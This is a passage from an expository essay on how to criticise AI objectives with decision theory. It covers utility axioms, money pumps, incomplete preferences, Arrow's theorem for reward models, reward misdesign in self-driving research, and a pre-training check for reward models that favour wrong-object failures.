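Usually the goal belongs to a designer and the machine only learns from the reward. Bowling and colleagues adapt the theorem to this case by applying the axioms to histories of what the designer observes, which may include more than the machine can see. For example, the robot's designer might read complaints from people whose parcels arrived broken. The designer's preferences must satisfy the axioms, and the rewards she sends must match them, but the machine doesn't need any preferences. The theorem guarantees that matching rewards exist, but not that the designer has found them. Bowling and colleagues give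 an algorithm that constructs the rewards from the preferences, but it would be of little use to a designer who can't say where her break-even points lie.

Psychologists have found many ways people's behaviour violates the four original axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from what people do to pursue it. This is fair when a designer can state a consistent goal despite acting inconsistently, but it doesn't show that all goals are consistent.

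### A limit that no gain can buy off

Suppose a delivery firm wants as much profit as possible, provided that the chance of a crash is at most 1%. It ranks any plan within the limit above any plan that exceeds it, and ranks plans within the limit by expected profit.

| Plan | Expected profit | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Drive carefully | £100 | 0% |
| Drive fast | £200 | 2% |
| Stay at the depot | £0 | 0% |
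| Toss a coin: drive carefully or stay | £50 | 0% |
| Toss a coin: drive fast or stay | £100 | 1% |

The firm prefers driving carefully to driving fast, because driving fast exceeds the limit on crash risk. But if it mixes each plan with staying at the depot, it prefers the mixture that includes driving fast, which violates independence. The firm also violates continuity. Suppose a brisk plan earns £150 with exactly a 1% chance of a crash, so that the firm ranks it above driving carefully, and driving carefully above driving fast. Adding any chance of driving fast to the brisk plan takes it over the limit and therefore below driving carefully, so no mixture of brisk and fast is exactly as good as driving carefully.

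The firm's best choice from the plans in the table is to toss a coin between driving carefully and driving fast, which gives an expected profit of £150. But if a firm maximises expected reward, some plan without a coin toss is always at least as good as any plan with one. So no reward maximised in this way can represent a goal that only a random plan achieves best. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, and Hamidi and Deacon apply the point to animals. An animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death within a budget may do best by foraging at random half the time.

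It isn't obvious whether the firm should give up the goal or the axiom. On days when the coin toss selects fast driving, people in the street face a 2% chance of a crash, and the lower risk on other days doesn't protect them. If 2% is too much to impose on them, the firm should apply the limit to every journey, which means never driving fast. It can then maximise profit among the remaining plans without violating any axiom. A limit on the average risk makes more sense for the animal, which bears all of the risk itself.

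The firm could instead put a price on a crash. At £1 million, a 2% chance of a crash costs £20,000, so driving fast ranks below driving carefully with or without the coin toss. But a fast trip would rank higher if it earned more than £20,100. If no profit should compensate for a crash, the firm can rank plans by their chance of a crash and use profit only to break ties. This satisfies every axiom except continuity, which Melvin Hausner dropped in 1953 to allow for goals with several dimensions. But if every journey carries some risk, a firm with this ranking would make no journeys. Most firms that say safety comes first must therefore accept some risk of a crash in exchange for profit, and a critic can reasonably ask at what rate.

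### The candidate who pays for nothing

The usual argument for transitivity is that someone with a preference cycle can lose money and gain nothing. In 1955 Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes gave the example of a job candidate, which Mongin retells. A head of department can offer three posts:

- a: a top-level post at $50,000
- b: an intermediate post at $55,000
- c: a low-level post at $60,000

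The candidate prefers job a to job b and job b to job c, because in each case the extra prestige makes up for a salary that is $5,000 lower. But he prefers c to a, because c pays $10,000 more. The head of department charges him $25 for each swap. Starting with c, he pays to move to b, then to a, then back to c. He now has the job he started with and is $75 poorer.

A candidate who looks ahead can avoid this. Suppose he knows that there will be at most three offers and that refusing one ends the bargaining. If he reached a, he would pay to go back to c, which he likes less than b. So when he holds b, he refuses to move to a. He therefore pays $25 once, for a post that he prefers to the one he had. Mongin thinks that a candidate who looks just one step ahead would pay nothing, since each post he could buy is worse than another he could get for the same $25.

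Newer versions of the argument work against people who look ahead. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) includes one that asks for the money at the start. Suppose the candidate already holds a and knows that he will face these choices:

1. Pay $25 to keep a and end the bargaining, or go on.
2. Take b and end the bargaining, or go on.
3. Take c, or keep a for nothing.

He would take c at the third choice, so at the second he is in effect choosing between b and c, and would take b. At the first, he is in effect choosing between b and a with $25 less. If he still prefers a after paying, he pays, although he could have kept a for nothing by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson shows that a longer series of offers can make him pay more than $1 million if a small bonus added to every option wouldn't change the candidate's preferences.

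An earlier version of the money pump repeated offers that the candidate had turned down, and assumed that he would still trust himself to choose rationally after an irrational choice. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this assumption by arranging the offers so that each choice he should make, if he reasons backwards from the last offer, ends the bargaining.

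The candidate could still escape by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan. But at the last step he would have to turn down c and keep a, even though he prefers c. Gustafsson assumes that what the candidate should do at each step depends only on what he can still get, and rejects the idea that an earlier plan gives him a reason to do otherwise.

Mongin objects that the argument assumes the candidate can put a price on each swap, so it relies on other axioms, such as completeness and continuity. He also thinks that some cycles are reasonable. In 1954 Kenneth May asked people to choose between possible spouses who differed in intelligence, beauty and wealth, and 17 of the 62 gave answers that formed a cycle. May suggested that they preferred whichever person was better in two of the three respects. This rule is sensible for anyone who can't weigh the qualities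 against each other, but it can lead to cycles.

Amos Tversky's example of an employer, which Mongin also discusses, is less convincing. The employer prefers the candidate with the higher intelligence score, but if two scores are within 3 points, the margin of error, she prefers the candidate with more years of experience. She prefers a first candidate with a score of 115 and seven years' experience to a second with 117 and three years, and the second to a third with 120 and no experience. But she prefers the third to the first, because 5 points is more than the margin of error, so her preferences form a cycle. A gap of 3 points is still some evidence, but she ignores it. If she gave each point a weight that reflected the test's reliability, the cycle would disappear and she would probably hire better people.

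Gustafsson claims to have compelling arguments of this kind for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. Calling his argument "the argument for transitivity" seems to me to make it sound more general than it is, since few people will ever meet such a head of department.

It shows only that a preference cycle can lead someone who reasons well to a result he judges worse than one he could have had for free. That is still a good reason to revise a cycle when one finds it.

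### Options that someone can't compare

Completeness needs its own argument, because people often seem unable to compare things. Abel and colleagues ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. They point out that a designer who writes down a reward function assumes such comparisons are always possible.

Being unable to compare two things differs from liking them equally. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley gives a test for telling them apart. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. She can still pick one when she has to, so the fact that people always choose something doesn't show that their preferences are complete.

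Robert Aumann doubted in 1962 that rational people must be able to compare everything, and he showed that part of the theorem still holds without completeness. There is still a utility function that gives a higher expected value to whichever of two options someone prefers. But it may also give one option a higher expected value when she can't compare the two, so we can't infer her preferences from it. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok represented such preferences by a set of utility functions, where someone prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks them that way. The range of weights that fitted the car passenger's answers works the same way. An optimiser with such a range can discard the trips that lose on every weight, but someone has to choose among the rest.

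Completeness is about what one agent or designer prefers. Hamidi and Deacon count the lack of a common scale for grass and grasshoppers as a failure of completeness, but a grasshopper could rank every outcome that matters to it even if nobody can rank grasshoppers against grass. Their argument works only against someone who thinks that evolution as a whole has preferences.

Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for completeness, which Gustafsson also discusses. Suppose the owner of the egg also has a dollar, and she swaps both for the album, then the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she has lost a dollar. Thornley replies that her preferences never forced her to make either swap. She can adopt a policy of refusing anything she likes less than something she has already turned down. Under that policy, once she has swapped the egg and the dollar for the album,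 she keeps the album, because she likes the egg alone less than the egg and the dollar.

Thornley shows that this policy never makes her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what offers are coming. Suppose the policy rules out the egg alone, and she likes the album even less than the egg. Then both possible results of the first swap are worse than the egg plus the dollar, so she would have foreseen this and refused that swap. The candidate with a preference cycle, by contrast, can follow his plan only by turning down a post that he prefers. The case for completeness is therefore weaker than the case for transitivity.

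Thornley was responding to a common argument in AI safety, that advanced systems will maximise expected utility because any system that doesn't will sometimes choose an option worse than another available to it. He points out that no theorem states this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about such losses, and others that are either concern beliefs or assume completeness. Critics have replied that money-pump arguments can justify the missing axioms. But those arguments depend on assumptions about how agents choose, and his policy shows that one of these is doubtful.

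Another reply is that the policy amounts to a preference for the album, since its owner will now always keep it when offered the egg. But she will keep it only because she turned down the egg and the dollar. If she had started with the album, she could have swapped it for the egg. Her choices depend on her past, which a fixed ranking of the two objects can't explain.

A stronger reply is that gaps in preferences can lead to missed gains. Suppose a council cares about journey times and air quality, can't weigh one against the other, and approves a project only if neither gets worse. It will be offered one of two projects, with equal probability. The first improves journey times by 3 points and worsens air quality by 1, and the second does the reverse. The council would reject either. If it had agreed in advance to accept whichever it was offered, each aim would have gained 1 point on average.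 So even a council that can't compare its aims has a reason to act as if it had weights. It has no reason yet to choose particular weights, because any ratio between 1/3 and 3 would lead it to accept both projects.

### Adding up people's utilities

In 1955, John Harsanyi applied similar reasoning to people instead of aims. He assumed that each person's preferences and a planner's preferences satisfy the four axioms, and that the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone else is. He proved that the planner must maximise a weighted sum of the individual utilities. If the planner also prefers one lottery to another whenever at least one person does and nobody has the opposite preference, the weights are positive.

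Two people are enough to see why. Suppose the present situation gives Ann, Ben and the planner a utility of zero. Outcome X raises Ann's utility to 1 and leaves Ben's at 0, and the planner gives it a utility of p. Outcome Y does the same for Ben, and the planner gives it q. Outcome Z raises both to 1. Now compare two lotteries:

- an even chance of X or Y
- an even chance of Z or the present situation

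Each lottery gives both Ann and Ben an expected utility of 1/2. They are therefore indifferent between the lotteries, so the planner must be too. The first lottery gives the planner an expected utility of (p + q)/2, and the second gives half the planner's utility for Z. These must be equal, so the planner's utility for Z is p + q.

Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that the theorem proves utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. The utilities in the theorem are numbers that fit people's preferences between lotteries, and nothing in the axioms makes them measures of how well off people are. Suppose Ann and Ben dislike risking their well-being, so that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. One policy gives Ann a well-being of 100 and Ben 0, while another gives each of them 49. The first has the higher total well-being, 100 against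 98. But if the planner weights their utilities equally, it chooses the second, which has the higher total utility, 14 against 10.

A defender of Harsanyi can answer that the risks people would take for something are the best evidence of how much good it would do them. That may be right, but this claim about well-being needs its own defence. The theorem doesn't settle the weights either. If we double all of Ann's utilities and halve her weight, the planner's ranking stays the same, so equal weights don't mean equal treatment until someone has put Ann's and Ben's utilities on a common scale. A bus authority that uses the theorem to defend minimising total waiting time therefore also has to argue that a minute's wait matters equally to every passenger.

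Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying independence to a planner. Suppose the planner has one dose of a medicine and thinks it equally good for Ann or Ben to get it. By independence, giving it to Ann outright is exactly as good as tossing a coin for it. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives Ben a fair chance. The planner can satisfy independence and still prefer the toss by counting "Ann gets the medicine after a fair toss" as a different outcome from "Ann gets the medicine".

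### What the axioms leave open

Redescribing outcomes in this way can excuse any behaviour, as Hausman warned. Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that even a robot that only twitches can count as maximising expected utility. If every history in which it twitches exactly as it does is given a utility of 1, and every other history 0, then its behaviour maximises a utility function that satisfies all four axioms. The same method would excuse the job candidate, who could say that a post he has paid to keep is a different outcome from the same post obtained for nothing.

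Gustafsson gives an answer similar to Broome's, that two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires people to be indifferent between them. This stops the candidate from inventing distinctions, but someone still has to judge that a fair toss is worth caring about and a robot's exact twitches are not. That judgement can't come from the axioms, because they apply only after someone has listed the outcomes.

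Even with a fixed list, the axioms don't determine which outcomes are good. If someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, so do the opposite preferences, since we can negate every utility. A bus company that wants passengers to wait as long as possible can be just as consistent as one that wants to shorten their waits.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards with words. A reward of 7 means nothing until we know how rewards add up and which preferences they stand for. They also list limits on risk, strict priorities and thresholds for "good enough" as ways to state goals that a reward depending only on the latest step can't express. Some of these are harder to compute with. Strict priorities, for example, don't suit dynamic programming, a standard method that finds the best action by working back from later results.

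A designer may therefore have chosen a reward because it was easy to optimise, even though the goal was a limit or a priority. The delivery firm would send a fast van on a trip worth £25,000 if it priced a crash at £1 million, but not if it banned driving fast. Both policies are consistent, so its managers would have to argue about whether £25,000 justifies a 2% chance of a crash.

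## Criticising an objective by finding inconsistencies

A critic can look for two kinds of inconsistency. First, the judgements behind an objective may contradict each other, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores fits all three preferences, so any objective built from them must contradict at least one. Second, the objective may contradict a judgement its owner won't give up. For example, a reward function for a self-driving car may give a higher total to a trip that ends in a crash than to staying parked, even though its designer is sure that the crash is worse.

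A critic can establish the first charge from the judgements alone, but to establish the second they have to work out what the objective implies and then ask its owner about those implications.

### Measuring how far judgements conflict

People can often say how much they prefer one option to another. Suppose a panel compares three bus timetables and prefers A to B by 2 points, B to C by 2 points, and A to C by 1 point. The margins are inconsistent, even though the preferences don't form a cycle, because the first two imply that A should be 4 points better than C.

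*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) measures this kind of conflict. It uses least squares to find the scores whose differences come closest to the stated margins. If the panel has compared every pair, an option's best-fitting score is its total margin over the others divided by the number of options. A scores (2 + 1)/3 = 1, B scores (−2 + 2)/3 = 0, and C scores (−2 − 1)/3 = −1.

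| | Stated margin | Margin from the scores | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C over A | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The scores leave 1 point unexplained at each step around the loop from A to B to C and back. The squares of the stated margins add up to 9 and those of the unexplained points to 3, so one third of the squared margins is cyclic. Jiang and colleagues call this share the cyclicity ratio. If the panel had instead preferred C to A by 1 point, its preferences would form a real cycle. The best-fitting scores would shrink to 1/3, 0 and −1/3, and the ratio would rise to 25/27, or about 93%.

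A conflict between margins can also come from the units. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C. If the margin is the difference between the percentages for and against, both margins are 60 points, and for them to add up A would have to beat C by 120 points, which is impossible. If the margin is the logarithm of the odds, both margins correspond to odds of 4 to 1, and they add up if the odds for A over C are 16 to 1, which means about 94% of people prefer A to C. So before criticising an objective for such a conflict, a critic should check that the conflict remains in other sensible units.

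Jiang and colleagues tried the method on six films, comparing ratings that the same Netflix customer gave in the same month. The ratio was 0.30 when they counted how many customers preferred each film, and 0.77 when they averaged the differences in stars. They also report 1.15 for a version based on ratios of stars. This is impossible under their own definition, because giving every film the same score would already bring the ratio down to 1, which is a reason to treat their figures with some caution.

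The conflict was worst between *Witness* and *October Sky*. In one loop that also included *The Waterboy*, the cyclic part was more than three times as large as the gap between the two films' scores. A critic could therefore object to an objective that relied on the order of these two films. The objection wouldn't apply to recommending either of them over *The Waterboy*, which scored far lower.

### Adding up many people's comparisons

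A group can have cyclic preferences even if everyone in it is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet pointed this out in 1785. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and another ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each majority is the same size, so the best-fitting scores are all zero and the cyclicity ratio is 100%.

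Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that changing the voting rule doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order. Then no rule can always produce a complete and transitive group ranking while meeting three conditions:

- If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two.
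- Nobody's preferences decide the group's ranking whatever the others want.

This matters for reward models, which are reward functions learned from data. Developers often train them on many people's judgements of which of two chatbot answers is better. The model gives each answer a number, and numbers can't form a cycle, so training will produce a ranking even if the people's combined preferences don't support one.

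Suppose three people rank answers A, B, C and two people rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B, and a majority prefers A to C. But if the margins are the differences in votes, the best-fitting scores are 2/3 for A, 4/3 for B and −2 for C, so an optimiser picks B. Without C, it would have picked A, so the method breaks Arrow's second condition.

Jiang and colleagues show that when everyone ranks every option, their method gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how many comparisons they win. Here B wins seven comparisons and A wins six. Developers usually fit reward models with a logistic curve instead of least squares, but this method also ranks answers by their wins if people compare every pair equally often.

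B may be the better choice, because everyone ranks it first or second, while two people rank A last. Someone who believes in majority rule would disagree. Either way, a developer who says that the model "learned what people prefer" has used a voting rule without defending it.

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thinks that Arrow's theorem may not constrain AI systems, partly because the theorem assumes that nobody can compare the strength of different people's preferences. The theorem need not constrain a system that knew how strongly each person felt, but a click on the better of two answers doesn't show how strongly the person prefers it. Eckersley also points out that learning an objective from people doesn't remove conflicts between their principles, because the same conflicts affect their choices when they supervise the machine.

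### Combining aims with different discount rates

Two aims can each be consistent and still produce an inconsistent objective when someone adds them up. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, but its value halves for each day the agent has to wait for it. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth of its value for each day of delay. The agent values each plan by adding the two totals:

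| Plan | Play | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow onwards, so the agent plays. The next day it faces the same choice and plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

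Pitis proves that this problem doesn't depend on these particular numbers. He applies Harsanyi's assumptions to aims instead of people, so the combined objective must be a weighted sum of the aims. He also assumes that every aim affects the result, and that tomorrow's plans are ranked the same way today as they will be tomorrow. These conditions can all hold only if the aims have the same discount rate.

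If two plans are equally good for work but not for play, their values under the combined objective differ only because of play, so delaying both plans by a day must halve the difference. If two plans are equally good for play but not for work, the same delay must multiply the difference by 0.9. A reward that depends only on the latest step has a single discount for that day, which can't be both 0.5 and 0.9.

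The agent can avoid the trap if its reward also depends on the past. If playing earns nothing once the agent has had its day off, it will play today and then work. Pitis proposes a general version of this remedy that adds one parameter for each aim. He leaves open whether there is a correct discount rate that everyone should use. Sharing one rate would remove the conflict.

The same problem could affect a household robot that serves a couple who differ in patience. Neither partner is making a mistake, so a critic who checked their preferences separately would find no fault. The critic has to look at how the designer combined those preferences.

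### Cycles that people can defend

Cyclic preferences are not always a mistake. In May's study of how people choose between possible spouses, 17 of the 62 people had cyclic preferences, while 21 ranked intelligence, beauty and wealth in order of importance and 24 traded them off consistently. Mongin warns that cycles may be less common in more natural settings, because May's questions had already broken each possible spouse down into these three qualities.

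Mongin nevertheless defends comparing two options one respect at a time and then combining the differences, the method that leads to such cycles. If one option is better in every respect, the person doesn't need to set any weights. Otherwise, they can decide at that point how to combine the differences. Mongin adds that this is closer to how people deliberate, by considering the arguments for and against.

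He concludes that cyclic choices are "weakly" rational in many situations, meaning that at least one ordinary idea of rationality supports them, though not necessarily all.

His discussion of a 1972 example by Colin Blyth suggests a limit to this defence. Three horses finish in the order A, B, C if it rains, B, C, A if it is damp and C, A, B if it is dry, and each kind of weather is equally likely. These orders form the same pattern as the rankings of Condorcet's voters. In a race between two horses, A beats B two times out of three, as B does C and C does A, so it makes sense to bet on a different horse in each race. But if all three run together, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. Someone who still preferred to bet on A over B, B over C and C over A would be ignoring probabilities that she knows. May's subjects, by contrast, had no agreed numbers for weighing beauty against wealth.

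By this standard, Tversky's employer, who ignores small gaps between test scores, has a weak defence of her cyclic preferences. Mongin considers them defensible and compares her to someone who can't feel the difference between baths at 17°C and 19°C, or between 19°C and 21°C, but can tell 17°C from 21°C. The employer, however, can see a two-point gap and chooses to ignore it.

Even a reasonable cycle of preferences is hard to turn into an objective. One of May's subjects could leave the choice open or decide on some other ground. An optimiser has to return an option, and in a cycle each option is worse than one of the others, so the designer has to add weights or some other rule. A critic can then object that the objective contains a decision never made by the person whose preferences it is supposed to represent, without having to call that person irrational.

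### Finding the risk that a reward accepts

Judgements can agree with each other and still conflict with the objective. In the review of 19 papers on self-driving cars that found so many rewards for means such as staying in the centre of the lane, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four shows that something is wrong with the reward:

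1. It rewards a means without a guarantee that this leaves the best behaviour unchanged.
2. It ranks two outcomes differently from how people agree they should rank.
3. It accepts more or less risk than people would.
4. It encourages a loophole that the trained system has found.

The other four are warnings: a missing outcome, an outcome counted twice, a reward tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

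To test how a reward function ranks outcomes, Knox and colleagues compared leaving the car parked with a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway. Nine of the ten papers they examined closely gave enough information for the comparison, and seven of those nine reward functions ranked the trip with the crash higher.

The break-even test measures how much risk an optimiser would take to maximise a given reward. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre, loses 1,000 points for each crash, and scores 0 if it stays parked. Driving scores a net 1,000 points over 2,000 km if the car crashes once in that distance, but loses a net 500 points if it crashes once in 500 km, which is worse than staying parked. The break-even point is one crash every 1,000 km. If the designer wouldn't let a car that crashes this often onto the road, the reward is inconsistent with her own judgement.

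The test relies on the continuity axiom, which guarantees that there is a break-even point. For trips of 10 km, a successful trip scores 10 and a crash halfway scores 5 − 1,000 = −995. If p is the chance of success at the break-even point, then

10p − 995(1 − p) = 0.

This gives 99.5 successful trips for each crash, or 995 km plus the 5 km of the trip that ended in the crash. The designer can also use the test in reverse. If she would accept at most one crash in 500,000 km, the penalty must be at least 500,000 points.

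Knox and colleagues roughly estimated from accident statistics that even the strictest of the nine reward functions allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where crashes matter less. All nine came from research projects from 2021 or earlier, so the results don't show how companies set the objectives of cars now on the road.

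A designer can defend a low penalty for crashing by pointing out that a learner starts as a bad driver. With a high penalty, the learner may find that staying parked is best and never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a low penalty and raise it to the proper level as the car improves. The low penalty is then a temporary aid to learning, and the designer doesn't have to defend it as a measure of how bad a crash is.

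All eight of the research teams that explained how they designed their rewards used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the car behaved acceptably. This can hide a bad objective, because the adjustments may suit one algorithm trained for a particular length of time. An algorithm that optimises the same reward more thoroughly may behave quite differently. To check for a loophole, Knox and colleagues suggest scoring a run that contains the undesirable behaviour, then scoring a version with that behaviour removed and as little else changed as possible. If the original run scores higher, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.

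### Counting reversed rankings

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison of rankings into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Someone ranks several runs, which may include gambles between runs, and the designer compares this ranking with the one from the reward function. Let P be the number of pairs that both rank the same way, Q the number that they rank in opposite ways, X the number tied only by the reward function, and Y the number tied only by the person. The coefficient is

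(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

It is 1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. As long as the runs start from the same conditions, it isn't affected by bonuses like the one the parcel robot gains on entering the lift and loses on leaving.

Suppose a successful drive scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash then scores 9 − 5 = 4. The reward function ranks the gamble above staying parked, but a sensible person would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

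Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions for a version of the simulated animal that has to eat and drink. The participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 runs. Without further information, they picked the reward function that led to better behaviour 65% of the time, and just over half of them did no better than chance. They picked the better one 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw a chart of the rankings as well. They also found the task less demanding with the extra information, but the time they saved was not statistically significant.

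The "expert" in this study was the task's own measure of success, which ranked the runs without error. Real experts make mistakes and disagree, and the coefficient assumes that their preferences contain no cycles. The study therefore shows that people can use a good ranking, but not that one is easy to get.

The coefficient also counts every reversed pair equally. In the driving example only one pair was reversed, but that reversal meant that a 10% chance of a crash was acceptable under the reward function. With 12 runs instead of four, there would have been 66 pairs, and a single reversal would have left the coefficient at 0.97. The break-even test would still have shown that a crash on one trip in six was acceptable under the reward function. A designer who uses the coefficient should therefore look at which pairs are reversed.

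### A check before training

A reward can rank success above every kind of failure and still make one kind of failure more common. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reports this with Robometer, a reward model that scores a robot's work from camera images. In a simulation, a robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet while the upper drawer was already partly open. Training on Robometer's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. Training instead on the simulator's own record of whether the robot had completed the task raised success by 13.9 points, and the change in how often it opened the wrong drawer was too small to distinguish from zero.

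Two common checks would have missed the fault, because success rose during training and Robometer seemed accurate. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scores the success higher 85% of the time. But this falls to 54%, hardly better than chance, when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. In most of the other failures, the robot achieved little and the failure was easy to recognise.

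Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that keeps a robot close to its original behaviour. Such training multiplies the frequency of each run by e^(r/β), where r is the run's reward, and then rescales the frequencies to add up to one. A larger β keeps the robot closer to its original behaviour. If β is large, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is higher than the average reward of the runs it competes with.

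In the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer runs averaged 0.61 and all runs together averaged 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If each run scored exactly the average for its type and β were 1, the frequencies would change as follows:

| Outcome | Average reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 0.64 | 17% | 23% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14% | 18% |
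| Other failure | 0.18 | 69% | 58% |

Opening the wrong drawer becomes more common because it scores far more than achieving nothing, although less than success. The reward contradicts the designer's judgement, which is presumably that opening the wrong drawer is no better than achieving nothing.

A designer can look for the problem before training. She runs the untrained robot, labels each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores the runs with the reward model. If the wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the runs they compete with, she should expect them to become more common. This check took 120 to 512 runs in the experiments, compared with 5,040 to train the robot once.

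The designer also has to know which outcomes compete. In another task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. It chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced a correct stack, and wrong stacks had to be compared with correct ones. Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong stacks would increase in one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

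The check gave the right answer in all nine studies, and seven of the nine predictions were made before training. Two of the studies tested a repair, which redrew the images with every object the instruction didn't mention back in its original place. Robometer's average score for wrong-drawer runs then fell below the overall average, and training no longer made those runs more common. The fault also occurred on a real robot, and the repair worked there too.

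This is a good record, but it comes from one group and two simulated tasks. The rule of comparing averages is exact only for weak optimisation. Training can also produce behaviour that the original robot never showed, which the formula can't predict. The check also depends on someone thinking of the failure. If nobody had given wrong-drawer runs their own label, they would have gone unnoticed among the other failures.

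### When the judgement should give way

A designer accused of such a clash can reply that the judgement is wrong and the objective is right. For example, someone may think that a careful car avoids changing lanes, and one of the papers Knox and colleagues reviewed penalised lane changes. But an objective that counts collisions can favour changing lanes to get away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The judgement was about a means to safety, so the designer can use evidence about collisions to correct it.

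It is harder to say what would correct a judgement about ends. Population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, has the clearest cases. Eckersley describes a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about four principles that most people find hard to reject. With invented numbers for how well each person's life goes, they lead to a cycle:

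1. Start with 1,000 people at 100. If we raise them to 101 and add a million people whose lives are worth living, at 1, the result is no worse.
2. It is at least as good to have the same 1,001,000 people all at 2, because this removes a large inequality and makes almost everyone better off.
3. It is better still if they are all at 3.
4. But 1,000 people with excellent lives, at 100, are at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living, at 3.

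The first three principles imply that the final population is better than the original one, which contradicts the fourth. So any objective that ranks all these populations must violate at least one of the principles. Maximising total welfare violates the fourth, because the final population has about 3 million points and the original has 100,000. Maximising average welfare violates the first, because adding the million people lowers the average from 100 to about 1.1.

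Every objective the designer could pick therefore conflicts with some strong judgement, so a critic can't show that the designer chose badly just by finding such a conflict. Some philosophers respond by giving up one of the principles. Michael Huemer, for example, argued in 2008 that we should accept that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a small, very happy one.

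Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any such choice into a powerful system while people disagree so much about it. He proposes an objective that leaves some comparisons open. At least two of the four have to stay open, because settling three would settle the fourth by transitivity.

Alternatively, the objective could give a probability that one population is better than another. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 100%. At least one principle therefore has at least a 25% chance of being violated.

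Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't use an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes. Leaving some pairs unranked makes the disagreement visible, but the system still has to do something. It could wait, ask a person or choose at random, and he admits that none of these is ideal. Waiting also has consequences, which may violate one of the principles.

To decide whether to give up the objective or the judgement, we need to know what supports each of them independently. A defender of total welfare can argue that every life worth living adds something good, and that our intuitions about a million lives are unreliable because nobody can imagine so many. A critic can answer that the fourth principle still seems right when the numbers are small. Both have reasons, so the theorem doesn't settle which of them is right.

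The reward functions that ranked a crash above staying parked are much easier to judge. People have excellent reasons for preferring the parked car, while little justified the weights except that, after some adjustment, a simulated car had driven acceptably with them.

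## Criticising an objective by comparing it with another

An objective can be consistent and fit every firm judgement its owner holds, and another objective may still serve better. Suppose a bus company picks the timetable with the shortest average wait, while a passenger group wants it to minimise the share of people who wait more than 20 minutes. The planners have drawn up two timetables:

| | Average wait | Passengers waiting over 20 minutes |
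|---|---|---|
| Timetable 1 | 6 minutes | 10% |
| Timetable 2 | 7 minutes | 2% |

The two objectives rank the timetables differently, so the argument matters. If one timetable were best on both measures, the company could ignore the passenger group until somebody drew up a new one. The table doesn't show which objective is better, because each comes out better by its own measure, as each did when an optimiser tried to choose its own objective. The group needs a standard that doesn't restate one of the two. The company says it wants people on buses instead of in cars, so it could run each timetable for three months and count the passengers. If more people ride under timetable 2, the company has a reason to change its objective even if it doesn't already care about long waits.

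### Differences of notation

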